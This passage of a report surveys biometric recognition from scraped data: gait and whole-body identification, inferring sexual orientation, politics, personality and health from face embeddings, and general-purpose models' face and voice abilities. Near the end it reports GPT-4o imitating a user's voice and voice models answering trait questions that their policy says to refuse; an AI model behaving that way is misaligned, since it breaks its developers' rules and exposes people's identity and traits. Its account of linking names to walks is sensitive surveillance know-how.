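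These tests are also small, with 1,000 people on file in Gait3D and 6,000 in GREW. GREW includes another 233,857 anonymous walks to make the search harder, but Fan and colleagues left them out for convenience.

### Whole bodies labelled by faces

The closest equivalent to VoxCeleb for bodies uses photos. *SapiensID* (Kim, Ye and colleagues, 2025) aims to build one model that recognises people from a close-up of the face, a full-length picture or anything in between. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, supported the work.

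To train it, the researchers made a dataset called WebBody4M. They gathered 94 million web images using 3.8 million celebrity names, cropped each image to its main person, and computed a face embedding. For each name, software then kept the largest group of pictures whose faces resembled one another. Because every picture in a search had some connection to the name, the researchers could accept looser matches than face recognition normally allows. They kept about 5% of the images, or 4.4 million pictures of 217,722 people.

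This is label transfer again, because the name matched to the face is applied to the clothes, build and posture in the rest of the picture. The method only works when the face is visible, so the team added pictures from older datasets for person re-identification, the task of recognising someone again on another camera. Researchers have often studied this task with surveillance footage such as DukeMTMC, which has since been withdrawn. The added pictures brought the total to 4.9 million images and 263,920 people. Kim and colleagues collected the new pictures to recognise people, so the purpose again changed when they took photos that others had published for their own reasons.

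SapiensID recognises people from still images rather than gait, so the fair comparison is with body-recognition models that also use still images. On five tests in which people change clothes, it averaged 66.3% across two accuracy measures, while the best existing body model averaged 30.2%. HAP, another existing design, scored at most 27.5% with older training data and 44.9% with WebBody4M, so both the data and the new design helped. These averages somewhat overstate SapiensID's lead because WebBody4M includes training pictures from several of the test datasets. But on CCDA, a test dataset that WebBody4M does not include, SapiensID ranked the right person first 61.8% of the time, while no model trained without WebBody4M exceeded 9%. On standard face tests, SapiensID scored 97.3%, against 97.6% for a dedicated face model.

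Some "body recognition" may rely mostly on the top of the picture. When Kim and colleagues hid everything except the top strip of each picture in a test called PRCC, accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 78.0%. When they hid only that strip, it fell to 29.1%. The lower body mattered more on another test, LTCC, where accuracy was 5.1% with the top strip alone and 42.4% with the whole picture. The training data also favors the upper body, with ankles visible in only about 17% of it.

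The team released web addresses and labels instead of the pictures, with code that downloads and prepares the dataset in one step. They say this respects copyright and privacy. It leaves the files under the control of whoever hosts them, but it also gives each user a list that links each person's pictures.

### Putting a name to a walk

GaitLU-1M can help a model learn how walks differ, but identifying someone by their walk also requires a reference recording of that person walking, stored with their name. Gait test sets use a number in place of the name and include several recordings of each person. Outside a test, someone has to link the reference recording to the person's name.

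If a camera films a man crossing a square and his face is clear for a moment, a face search may find his name. The tracker has already linked that moment to the rest of his walk, so the name could be attached to his gait embedding, much as VoxCeleb used face recognition to attach names to voices. The system might then recognise him later from behind, or when he is too far away for face recognition.

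There seems to be no published report of anyone using scraped video to build a large collection of walks linked to names. WebBody4M comes closest, but it contains still images. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* describes a system that combines face, body shape and gait to recognize people, but the system does not build such a collection. A company or an intelligence agency would not have to publish such a project. Clearview, which has a collection of named faces, listed gait among its plans in 2021.

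There are practical obstacles too. A face is clearest when someone walks towards the camera, but the later recording may show them from the side, and gait recognition is weak at matching front views to side views. A reference from one afternoon also shows only one outfit, so a change of clothes makes matching harder. Web videos of famous people often show them seated or from the waist up, while the walking videos behind GaitLU-1M show plenty of full-length strides, but mostly by people who are not famous. A search engine for ordinary people's faces could identify them. The released GaitLU-1M files can't be used for this because the faces have been removed, but the same search terms would still find city walking videos.

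SapiensID can compare a distant figure directly with a portrait, without a reference recording of the person's walk, because it places faces and whole bodies in the same embedding space. In a test that matched drone footage to face photos, it ranked the right person first 39.2% of the time using the whole body, compared with 29.1% for a dedicated face model. With ordinary surveillance video, using the whole body gave no advantage (72.6% against 75.6%), presumably because the faces were large enough to recognize.

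Camera archives are another source of video for such matching, and their owners may not control what happens to it. In September 2026, *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition* (Koebler, 2026) described a proposal involving Flock, whose cameras read licence plates for American police. Flock's chief executive had promised, "We will not add facial recognition to our devices." But in May a salesperson from another company, VIDIZMO, had written to the deputy police chief of Johnson City, Tennessee, offering to combine Flock data and body-camera footage in one system that investigators could search by face. VIDIZMO's chief executive told Koebler that the company had not yet built the tool for exporting Flock data or run face recognition on any Flock footage, and that Flock had been neither involved nor informed. He added that an agency could already import clips it had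 exported under its own authorised access. The police department said it never took a call with VIDIZMO. Flock's promise covers its devices, but not clips that police have exported.

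## From identity to emotion, age, health and other traits

Recognising people by voice or gait requires recordings of them speaking or walking, but the embeddings that a face-recognition system already stores are often enough to estimate people's traits without new recordings. These embeddings predict sex, age and hairstyle well, but politics and sexual orientation much less accurately. Researchers disagree about what the weaker results mean.

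### What a face embedding keeps

A face model is trained only to tell people apart. Sex, age and ancestry help with that, so the model encodes these traits without ever receiving labels for them. It also encodes things people can take off, such as glasses and lipstick, probably because photos of the same celebrity tend to share a style, so even a beard is a useful clue. Training also stops adjusting the model once it places a person's photos clearly closer to each other than to anyone else's, so some information about whatever else was in the picture remains.

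To find out what an embedding contains, researchers freeze the face model, meaning that they leave it exactly as it is. They compute embeddings for photos of people whose trait they know and train a small classifier on those lists of numbers. The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the embedding, w is a list of weights with one for each number in z, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the person has the trait. Training chooses w and b to minimise

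−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

over the labelled photos, where y is 1 for people with the trait and 0 for the rest. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, (0.2, −0.5, 0.8), and training had settled on weights of (1, −2, 3) and a constant of −2. The sum would be 0.2 + 1.0 + 2.4 − 2 = 1.6, and p would be 83%. With a real embedding of 512 numbers, the probe has 513 values to learn, while the face model has tens of millions. Most of the work was done when somebody trained the face model.

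Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, used a slightly larger classifier of this kind to test 113 attributes. They used versions of two well-known face models, FaceNet and ArcFace, trained on MS1M, a collection of celebrity photos that Microsoft had gathered from the web and withdrawn the year before. The labelled photos came from two other public datasets, CelebA with 40 attributes and Labeled Faces in the Wild with 73. Nobody appeared in both the training and test photos.

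The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without an attribute, so that guessing scores 50%. They called an attribute easily predictable if the classifier exceeded 90% across all test photos, and predictable if it did so only on the half of the photos where it was most confident. Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable and another 35 were predictable, for a total of 74. The figures below are for FaceNet on CelebA.

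| Attribute | Balanced accuracy, all photos | Balanced accuracy, most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Grey hair | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| Wearing lipstick | 92.8% | 99.4% |
| Young | 85.5% | 96.4% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 92.9% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 70.8% |

The classifier detected hair, beards and accessories more easily than noses and face shapes. This surprised the researchers, because the shape of a face should help most in recognising someone.

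The total of 74 is a little high. Attributes such as "male" and "bald" appear in both datasets and count twice, and where the two face models differ, the category is based on the better result. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, for example, the classifier recognised Asian faces with 95.5% balanced accuracy from FaceNet embeddings but only 66.2% from ArcFace embeddings, and the attribute still counted as easily predictable. Some labels, such as "attractive", are opinions. But a low score does not show that an embedding lacks the information, because a better classifier or more data might make it detectable.

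Developers have moved to larger face models since 2020, but they still train them to separate identities, so there is no reason to expect that the embeddings have stopped revealing other attributes. A company that deleted its photos and kept only the embeddings could still estimate many of these attributes. It would lose information about the background and most of what lies outside the face.

### Emotion labels for voices

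A face embedding can't be used on an audio-only recording, so a developer needs a voice model. Label transfer can supply its training labels. Most datasets of emotional speech had used actors, and few had more than 50 speakers, because labelling natural speech by hand is expensive. In *Emotion Recognition in Speech using Cross-Modal Transfer in the Wild* (2018), Albanie, Nagrani and colleagues, from the Oxford group that made VoxCeleb, used a face model to do the labelling instead.

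Researchers took a network trained to tell people apart on the 3.3 million photos in VGGFace2 and retrained it on FERPlus, a set of about 35,000 face pictures. Ten annotators had labeled each picture as neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt. Because annotators often disagreed, the network learned to predict how their votes would split. It agreed with the annotators on 88.8% of the test pictures, a record at the time.

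The team ran this network on VoxCeleb's interviews, taking a frame every 0.24 seconds, or about 5 million frames. A speaker's face often looks neutral between words, so they kept each emotion's highest score in each clip. They published the result as EmoVoxCeleb, a derivative dataset, meaning one made by cropping, cleaning, relabelling or extending an earlier dataset. It adds estimated emotions to VoxCeleb's clips, which are already labelled with the speakers' names.

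The voice model then received four seconds of sound at a time and learned to reproduce the face model's scores for the same clip. Both sets of scores first went through the formula

p_i = exp(x_i / T) / Σ_j exp(x_j / T)

where x_i is the raw score for emotion i and T is a constant called the temperature, which the team set to 2. If the only two scores were 4 for neutral and 2 for happiness, a temperature of 1 would give neutral 88% and a temperature of 2 would give it 73%. The flatter split helped because the face model called most frames neutral, so the useful information lay in the smaller scores for other emotions.

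Albanie and colleagues used the AUC to measure how closely the voice model's predictions matched the face model's. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clip with an emotion scores higher than a randomly chosen clip without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The voice model reached 0.71 on new clips of people in its training data and 0.69 on clips of other people. The small gap suggests that it had not simply learned which celebrities tend to smile. These averages leave out disgust, fear and contempt, which are rare in interviews.

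They also tested the model on two sets of acted speech with six emotions each, after fitting a small linear layer to translate its eight scores into the new categories.

| Test set | Chance | Voice model | Face model that supplied its labels | Earlier voice classifier trained on labelled speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RML (eight speakers, six languages) | 16.7% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 65.3% |
| eNTERFACE (English) | 16.7% | 34.3% | 48.3% | 47.1% |

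The voice model learned to recognise emotion to some extent, but it performed well below a classifier trained on labelled speech. The face model used as its teacher was right less than half the time on eNTERFACE, and its errors carried over to the voice model. Albanie and colleagues pointed out that saying "o" can make a face look surprised, and that celebrities may not behave naturally in interviews. These results are from 2018, and developers now usually start from much larger speech models that learn first from unlabelled recordings. EmoVoxCeleb matters here because its labels came from photos collected for face recognition and its sound from videos collected for speaker recognition. The people who uploaded the videos had neither use in mind.

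### Whether an expression shows what someone feels

Albanie and colleagues defined emotion recognition as predicting the emotion that human annotators would assign, because nobody knew what the speakers felt. Psychologists disagree about how often the annotators would be right.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked how reliably people make a given expression when they feel the matching emotion, and how often people who make that expression feel that emotion and not something else. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and people often scowl when they feel a different emotion or none at all.

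Later work gives them some support. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photos of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the faces differently when they could read the scenario.

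The strongest evidence on the other side is in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial response to a video was a highly accurate predictor of the average feelings it produced, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures. Expressions also varied a lot between individuals.

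These findings are compatible because averaging over many viewers cancels out the ones who kept a straight face. A film studio may learn something about whether a scene is frightening from a hundred faces, but an employer watching one worker on a video call has only one face and nothing to average. Most proposed uses of emotion recognition on a scraped corpus are like the employer's, since they attach a feeling to one person in one clip.

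The test material is also a problem. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused three questions: what faces people make when they feel something, how accurately observers infer that feeling, and how observers react to a face regardless of what the person feels. Posed pictures can only help answer the last. When a model agrees with annotators on posed or acted material, as in the tests of RML and eNTERFACE, this shows only that it can imitate observers. Such doubts helped persuade the European Union to ban most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

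### Sexual orientation

Everyone agrees that faces move with emotion, but Kosinski and Wang made a more disputed claim, that a still photo of a face can reveal sexual orientation. Their paper, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, appeared online in 2017, and Kosinski, a Stanford researcher, has defended it ever since. They took 35,326 photos from public profiles on an American dating site, all of white people who had described themselves as gay or straight, and turned them into embeddings with VGG Face, the Oxford model whose photo dataset also supplied the names for VoxCeleb. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups.

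Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, Kosinski and Wang's classifier correctly identified the gay man 81% of the time. The equivalent figure for women was 71%. With five photos per person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women, while human judges working from single photos managed 61% and 54%. Kosinski and Wang said that they had not built a "gaydar" and that the information was already present in the output of ordinary face-recognition software. As a possible cause, they pointed to a theory that hormones before birth influence both face shape and orientation, which fitted their finding that gay men's faces looked slightly more feminine on average and lesbians' slightly more masculine.

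Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, offered a simpler explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that lesbians wore less eyeshadow than straight women, gay men were more likely than straight men to wear glasses and to say they liked how they looked in them, and young straight men were more likely than young gay men to have beards. When one of two women was lesbian and the other straight, guessing which was which from eyeshadow alone was right 63% of the time. Using seven yes/no questions about appearance and working outdoors raised this to 70%, about the same as the face model with one photo.

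They also thought that straight men tend to hold the camera low when photographing themselves, which enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead. VGG Face is sensitive to such differences. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, had trained a classifier on its output that distinguished happy faces from neutral ones 92% of the time and picked out every face turned to the right in 576 test images.

Kosinski and Wang replied that the classifier did about as well on Facebook photos, and that it could still separate the groups from the outline of the face alone. They also argued that a network trained to recognise the same person across photos would concentrate on fixed features. Terhörst and colleagues' results count against this last point, because the embeddings they tested contained more information about hair and makeup than about the shape of the face. The Facebook test is not strong evidence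 either, because people also choose their Facebook photos. In an earlier study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, people picked out gay men from Facebook photos 58% of the time, but only 52% when friends had posted the pictures.

Two replications tested these explanations. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, used 20,910 dating-site photos of people from many countries. The AUC with one photo was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, whereas the original classifier did better on men. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation, at most 0.16. Balancing the men's photos so that equal numbers in each group had facial hair, or glasses, left the AUC almost unchanged at about 0.67, which is evidence against the most obvious versions of the grooming explanation.

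Leuner then blurred each photo down to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, too coarse to show a jawline. A classifier using only those 25 squares scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, about the same as one that used the measured positions of facial features. The outline of the face was among the best clues in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's.

Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the original paper, went further in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). Wang masked each photo until only a thin border of background was left, and a classifier could still predict sexual orientation better than chance. A classifier given only the overall brightness of red, green and blue also beat chance. Gay men in the sample had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men.

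Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications, and the prediction does work, but the explanation based on face structure has held up poorly. Their fallback argument is that predictions based on grooming are no less of a privacy threat, since people make many grooming choices without thinking and would find it hard to change them all. That seems correct for photos people chose and posted themselves, which make up most of a scraped corpus. The argument gives much less reason to expect the same result from passport photos or surveillance cameras.

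### How often a positive result is right

An AUC compares one person who has the trait with one who does not, as if the two groups were the same size. In the world they are usually not. Let a test have 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of people with the trait, and 80% specificity, meaning that it clears 80% of people without it. The share of positive results that are correct is then

(0.8 × r) / (0.8 × r + 0.2 × (1 − r))

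where r is the share of people who have the trait. If r is 5%, this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. The table shows the same test applied to 10,000 people.

| People with the trait | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |

Critics of the sexual orientation study raised this early on, and Kosinski and Wang responded with an example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photos of each. Calling everyone straight would be right 93% of the time, better than the classifier's 91%, but Kosinski and Wang consider that comparison irrelevant. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, compared with seven in a random 100. Nine of the top ten were gay.

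Both sides have the arithmetic right, and which figure matters depends on the user. A classifier like this could tell a man little about whether his neighbour is gay. But a police force in a country that punishes homosexuality might be satisfied with a list of 100 men, 53 of whom are not gay.

### Politics and personality

Political views are closer to an even split, so base rates matter less. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, studied 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Most were users of a dating site, which supplied their photos in 2017. The other 108,018 had taken a personality quiz through Facebook and agreed to research use, and Kosinski describes consent only for this group. A face model pre-trained on VGGFace2 photos turned each face into 2,048 numbers, and a linear probe used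 them to predict whether the person was liberal or conservative. A simpler method that compared each face with the average liberal and the average conservative did almost as well.

Kosinski's probe picked the conservative correctly in 72% of liberal–conservative pairs from the American dating site and 73% from Facebook. People are right about 55% of the time, and a 100-question personality test reached 66% among the Facebook users. In America, older people, men and white people are more likely to be conservative, but accuracy was still 69% when Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Probes trained on one country or website and tested on another averaged 68%.

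The study's task was easier than it would be in practice because Kosinski left out about half of the dating site's users, who had called themselves centrists, chosen another label or said they did not know. Someone who ran the probe on a random profile would often have to choose between two labels when neither was correct.

Kosinski looked for cues to political orientation. Head angle alone predicted it with 58% accuracy, expression with 57%, and all the measurable features together, including glasses and facial hair, with only 59%. Liberals in the sample tended to face the camera more directly. These features leave most of the signal unexplained, and *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (2023) noted that nobody had yet mapped which parts of such pictures the classifiers used, or even confirmed that the faces themselves were relevant.

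In 2024 Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang tested laboratory photos of 591 people, with pose, expression and grooming held constant. After they removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the model's estimates correlated with political orientation at 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. The face itself may therefore contain a small signal, and the way people photograph themselves may contain a good deal more. Kosinski made a similar point when Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021) asked him about the comparison with physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces. He said the research concerned facial images, which also reflect self-presentation and image quality.

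In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) ran the LinkedIn photos of 96,000 MBA graduates through a model that scores five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The scores predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools, their pay, their seniority and their choice of industry. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, the model came from a 2020 paper in the journal *Scientific Reports*.

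In the newest version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues (2026) report that the scores predict about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background, and are only weakly related to test scores. Gizmodo called the work phrenology and pointed to investigations that had found commercial personality tools extremely unreliable. Knowledge at Wharton describes several mechanisms the researchers have proposed. Genes and hormones could affect both face and character, and people could develop traits that match how others treat them.

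A more ordinary explanation is that people's careers partly shape their LinkedIn photos. Bankers and teachers dress differently for them, and well-paid people can hire photographers. A correlation with pay also would not prove that the model measures personality. If employers favour people with a certain look, a model can predict salaries just by detecting that look. Employers who then hired by the model's score would reinforce that preference. Guenzel and colleagues warn about statistical discrimination and say that companies increasingly use such screening.

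### Age and survival

Estimating health from a face has better support, because researchers can check the estimate against what happened to the patient. In *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs*, Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025) asked whether people who look older than they are die sooner. Doctors already judge patients partly by how they look, but informally and with varying results.

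Bontempi and colleagues trained the system on 58,851 people aged 60 or over whom they presumed healthy. Of these, 56,304 came from IMDb-Wiki, a collection of photos scraped from the film database IMDb and from Wikipedia, with ages calculated from dates of birth. Its creators built it to estimate age, and nobody checked the health of the people in it. The team then applied the system to photos of 6,196 cancer patients in the Netherlands and the United States.

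On average, the patients looked 4.79 years older than their real age. In the largest group, 4,906 people with many kinds of cancer, each extra decade of apparent age was associated with a 15% higher risk of death at any given time, after adjustment for actual age and other factors. For a patient who looked five years older than their real age, the risk would be about 7% higher. The effect is modest, but it appeared in all three patient groups. The score also helped doctors predict which patients with incurable cancer would survive, raising their AUC from 0.74 to 0.80.

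In a later study, researchers at Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group behind much of this work, measured how quickly patients' faces aged across several routine photos and found that those whose faces aged faster had lower survival. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, a 2026 lung cancer study, cautions that the face age model works mainly for people aged 60 or over, that the study's patients were mostly white, and that the study did not account for sun exposure or cosmetic procedures.

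FaceAge complicates any simple rule against reuse. It has a plausible medical benefit, but it was trained on photos of actors and public figures who had no idea they were contributing to cancer research. The hospital photos are a separate matter, since a clinic has its own relationship with its patients. But a finished model can be used outside the clinic. A life insurer could run a similar model on profile pictures, and applicants might never learn why their premiums had gone up. Lighting, makeup and filters would also make the estimates less accurate. Commercial interest is likely, since Mass General Brigham has filed provisional patents on two more facial health algorithms.

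Such data also comes from sources other than scraping. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* (2026) trained age models on police mugshots, whose subjects had even less choice about posing than people in scraped photos. The paper found that side views worked almost as well as front views.

### Harm from wrong inferences

Regulators cannot concentrate only on the systems that work, because inaccurate ones can also do harm, depending on what somebody does with the result. In the example with a 5% trait, the test wrongly flags 1,900 people, and all of them are at risk if the trait is one that an employer or a government punishes. Leuner noted that at least eight countries had the death penalty for homosexual acts. A man whom a classifier wrongly labels as gay cannot prove that he isn't, and having to deny it may itself put him in danger.

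A personality model sold to many employers would do more harm than a prejudiced interviewer, who affects only the applicants they meet, because it would reject the same person everywhere for the same reason. Belief that such a system works can do harm before anyone uses it. Todorov argued that talk of reading character from faces might encourage repressive governments to try it, and Leuner added that the idea alone is enough to frighten the groups concerned.

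A classifier can also make an old prejudice look like a measurement. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a 2016 Chinese paper in which researchers claimed to identify criminals from ID photos with nearly 90% accuracy. Such a model learns from conviction records, so it will reproduce any bias the police and courts had, and its scores may then draw police attention to more people with similar faces.

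The researchers who found these effects disagree about the remedy. Kosinski and Wang doubt that laws or technology can protect everyone's privacy, and think the safety of gay people depends more on tolerance and human rights. Dawei Wang concluded that masking or blurring a photo does not reliably hide the signal, so companies and governments have to take responsibility for protecting people. That argument is stronger for scraped photos, because people cannot mask or blur copies that others have already made.

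## Biometric abilities in general-purpose models

The builders of the systems described so far wanted to recognise people or infer something about them, even when the people who posted the photos and videos had no such aim. Developers train general-purpose models on broad web data for many tasks, none of them specifically biometric, but some of these models still learn to recognise people.

### Captions as labels

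CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text. One network turns images into embeddings, and a second does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks until each image's embedding is closer to the embedding of its own text than to those of other texts. Fan and colleagues used much the same method for walks, but each matching pair was two clips of the same walk.

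News sites, fan pages and encyclopedias often print a person's name beside their photo. To match many such photos to the same name, a network has to find what they have in common, which is mostly the face, since clothes and backgrounds change. The captions in effect served as face labels, although CLIP's developers did not label any faces themselves.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) tested whether a general-purpose model could identify celebrities in photos without further training. The developers turned a list of celebrity names into text embeddings and, for each of about 8,000 celebrity photos, picked the name with the closest embedding.

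| Names to choose from | Correct name | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 43.3% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 0.05% |

These results are five years old, and the researchers said at the time that the model's performance was not competitive with commercial celebrity recognition. The test was also easier than a real search, in which the right name may not be on the list. But the researchers expected more powerful models to need fewer photos of a person to link a face with a name, which would extend the ability to less famous people.

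The same method can also be used to infer traits, because a user can type any description in place of a name. On the FairFace test set, CLIP classified gender correctly more than 95% of the time for every racial group. The researchers then added labels such as "thief" and "criminal", along with some for animals. CLIP chose a crime-related label for 16.5% of the male faces and 9.8% of the female ones. It gave 35.0% of children aged three to nine a crime-related or non-human label, but only 4.3% when "child" was also an option. The results depended heavily on which labels the researchers included.

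Other general-purpose models learn by predicting the next piece of a sequence, which may mix text, images and sound. A model can complete a caption more easily if it recognises the person in the picture, and continue a recording more easily if it has learned what the speaker sounds like. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a sign of this, reporting that in rare cases during testing GPT-4o, a model for text, images and sound, replied in an imitation of the user's voice.

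### Refusals in voice and image models

OpenAI described GPT-4o's risks and safety tests in a document called a system card. It asked more than 100 outside testers to look for problems, such as the model identifying people or inferring sensitive traits, and built scored tests from some of their findings. For the speech tests, it mostly converted written prompts to audio with a speech synthesiser and scored the text of the replies.

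OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify anyone by voice. The model could still name a speaker if the words in the recording explicitly identified them, and it could give the source of a famous quotation. For example, it should name Abraham Lincoln if someone recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but refuse to identify a celebrity saying an ordinary sentence. The policy on traits depended on whether a voice could plausibly reveal them. The model should give a hedged answer about accent or nationality, and refuse to guess race, religion, intelligence, political views, sexual preference or criminal history.

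| What OpenAI tested | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to identify a speaker when it should | 83% | 98% |
| Answering when it should, as with famous quotations | 70% | 83% |
| Following the policy on traits | 60% | 84% |

The scores measure whether the model followed the policy, not what it could do. A model that always refused to identify speakers would get a perfect score for refusing whether or not it could recognise voices. OpenAI did not publish how many speakers GPT-4o could have identified. The released version mishandled about one in six questions about traits.

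Outside researchers found that GPT-4o refused some requests more consistently than others. *The Model Hears You* (2025) tested it with 43 synthetic voices, and it refused every direct request to state a speaker's gender. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), the model refused nearly all questions about age and gender. It also refused one test of whether two recordings came from the same speaker but answered another that was essentially the same. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* tested a later audio version, which mentioned the speakers' gender in 99% of its replies when comparing voices and was right 97% of the time. OpenAI had listed gender identity among the traits that a voice alone cannot establish.

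OpenAI released newer voice models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, in July 2026. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists speaker identification and sensitive traits among the areas that testers examined, starting with versions that had no safety training. The card gives scores for areas such as sexual content, self-harm and personal data, but none for identifying speakers or inferring traits, so outsiders cannot compare the new models with GPT-4o's 98% and 84%. OpenAI says later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes.

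Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Contextual Identity Laundering*, states that its model Claude "cannot be used to name people in images". Such a refusal does more to prevent identification from the face than from the rest of the picture. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes models that can crop an image and search the web while they reason, so a photo's surroundings may reveal an identity that the face alone would not.

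### Comparisons with specialised systems

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether 27 open models could tell if two face photos showed the same person, using pairs from six test sets. Guessing would score 50%, and 13 of the models averaged below 54%. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%. A specialised model trained on a version of MS1M, the celebrity collection that Microsoft withdrew, averaged 97.3%. The gap was widest for photos taken 30 years apart, where Qwen2-VL-7B scored 66.0% and the specialised model 98.3%. On a separate test of racial bias, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 76.7% for white faces and 60.4% for African faces, while the specialised model scored above 97% for every group.

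Newer general models do much better. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 and three other open models on 200,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of web photos of mostly well-known people, and compared them with specialised models, including MagFace.

| Measure (lower is better) | Gemma 4 (31B) | MagFace |
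|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 1.30% | 5.57% |
| Same-person pairs missed, with 0.1% of strangers matched | 6.88% | 6.12% |
| Same-person pairs missed, with 0.01% of strangers matched | 21.38% | 6.20% |

Gemma probably does not recognise faces better than MagFace, despite its lower equal error rate. In the Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel benchmark, a specialised model got 99.83% of pairs from the same photo collection right, so MagFace's 5.57% error rate looks far too high. MagFace also missed about 6% of pairs at both strict thresholds, which suggests that a fixed share of the photos were processed badly before the comparison, perhaps when software cropped the faces. Gemma received the uncropped photos. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) found that general models rely on the context around a face, and two photos from the same press conference are easier to match if the podium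 is visible. In a large search, which requires a strict threshold, Gemma would miss over three times as many matches as MagFace.

Naming a face without a list of names to choose from is harder for some models. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly in all four photos of each, but Cristiano Ronaldo in only one of four and Lionel Messi in none. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) used 5,000 multiple-choice questions to test 28 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a wider range of face tasks, such as age estimation. It found significant room for improvement in all 28.

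General models read expressions poorly too. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on about 11,000 pictures. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the labels 61.6% of the time. On FERPlus, the picture set behind EmoVoxCeleb's emotion labels, none exceeded 72.3%, while Albanie and colleagues' specialised network had reached 88.8% in 2018. GPT-5 scored only 23.2% overall. Zhang and colleagues think that GPT-5 could not make out blurry faces and defaulted to "neutral", but training to avoid guessing people's feelings could produce the same pattern. *Chehre* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Flash, among others, on 2,111 videos of facial expressions, and accuracy was again low.

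The gap between general-purpose models and specialised systems is largest for voices. On the standard VoxCeleb test, the equal error rates in *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* ranged from 22.6% for the audio version of GPT-4o to 45.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.89% for a specialised system. GPT-4o's error rate rose to 38.9% on a harder test where both speakers were always the same gender, so it had probably been relying on gender and other broad cues. Models can also guess a speaker's traits from what the person says. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) controls for this by having models guess from a transcript alone, and it scores refusals separately from correct guesses.

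### What changes when people can download a model

A low benchmark score may mean only that a model cannot express what it has learned in its answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open chat model, scored 50% on every set in the Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel benchmark, no better than guessing. LLaVA processes pictures with CLIP's image network, which its developers left unchanged. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) compared pictures directly using embeddings from the image networks of 41 models, including LLaVA. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of different-person pairs, LLaVA's embeddings correctly matched 91.7% of same-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, one of the sets in the earlier benchmark.

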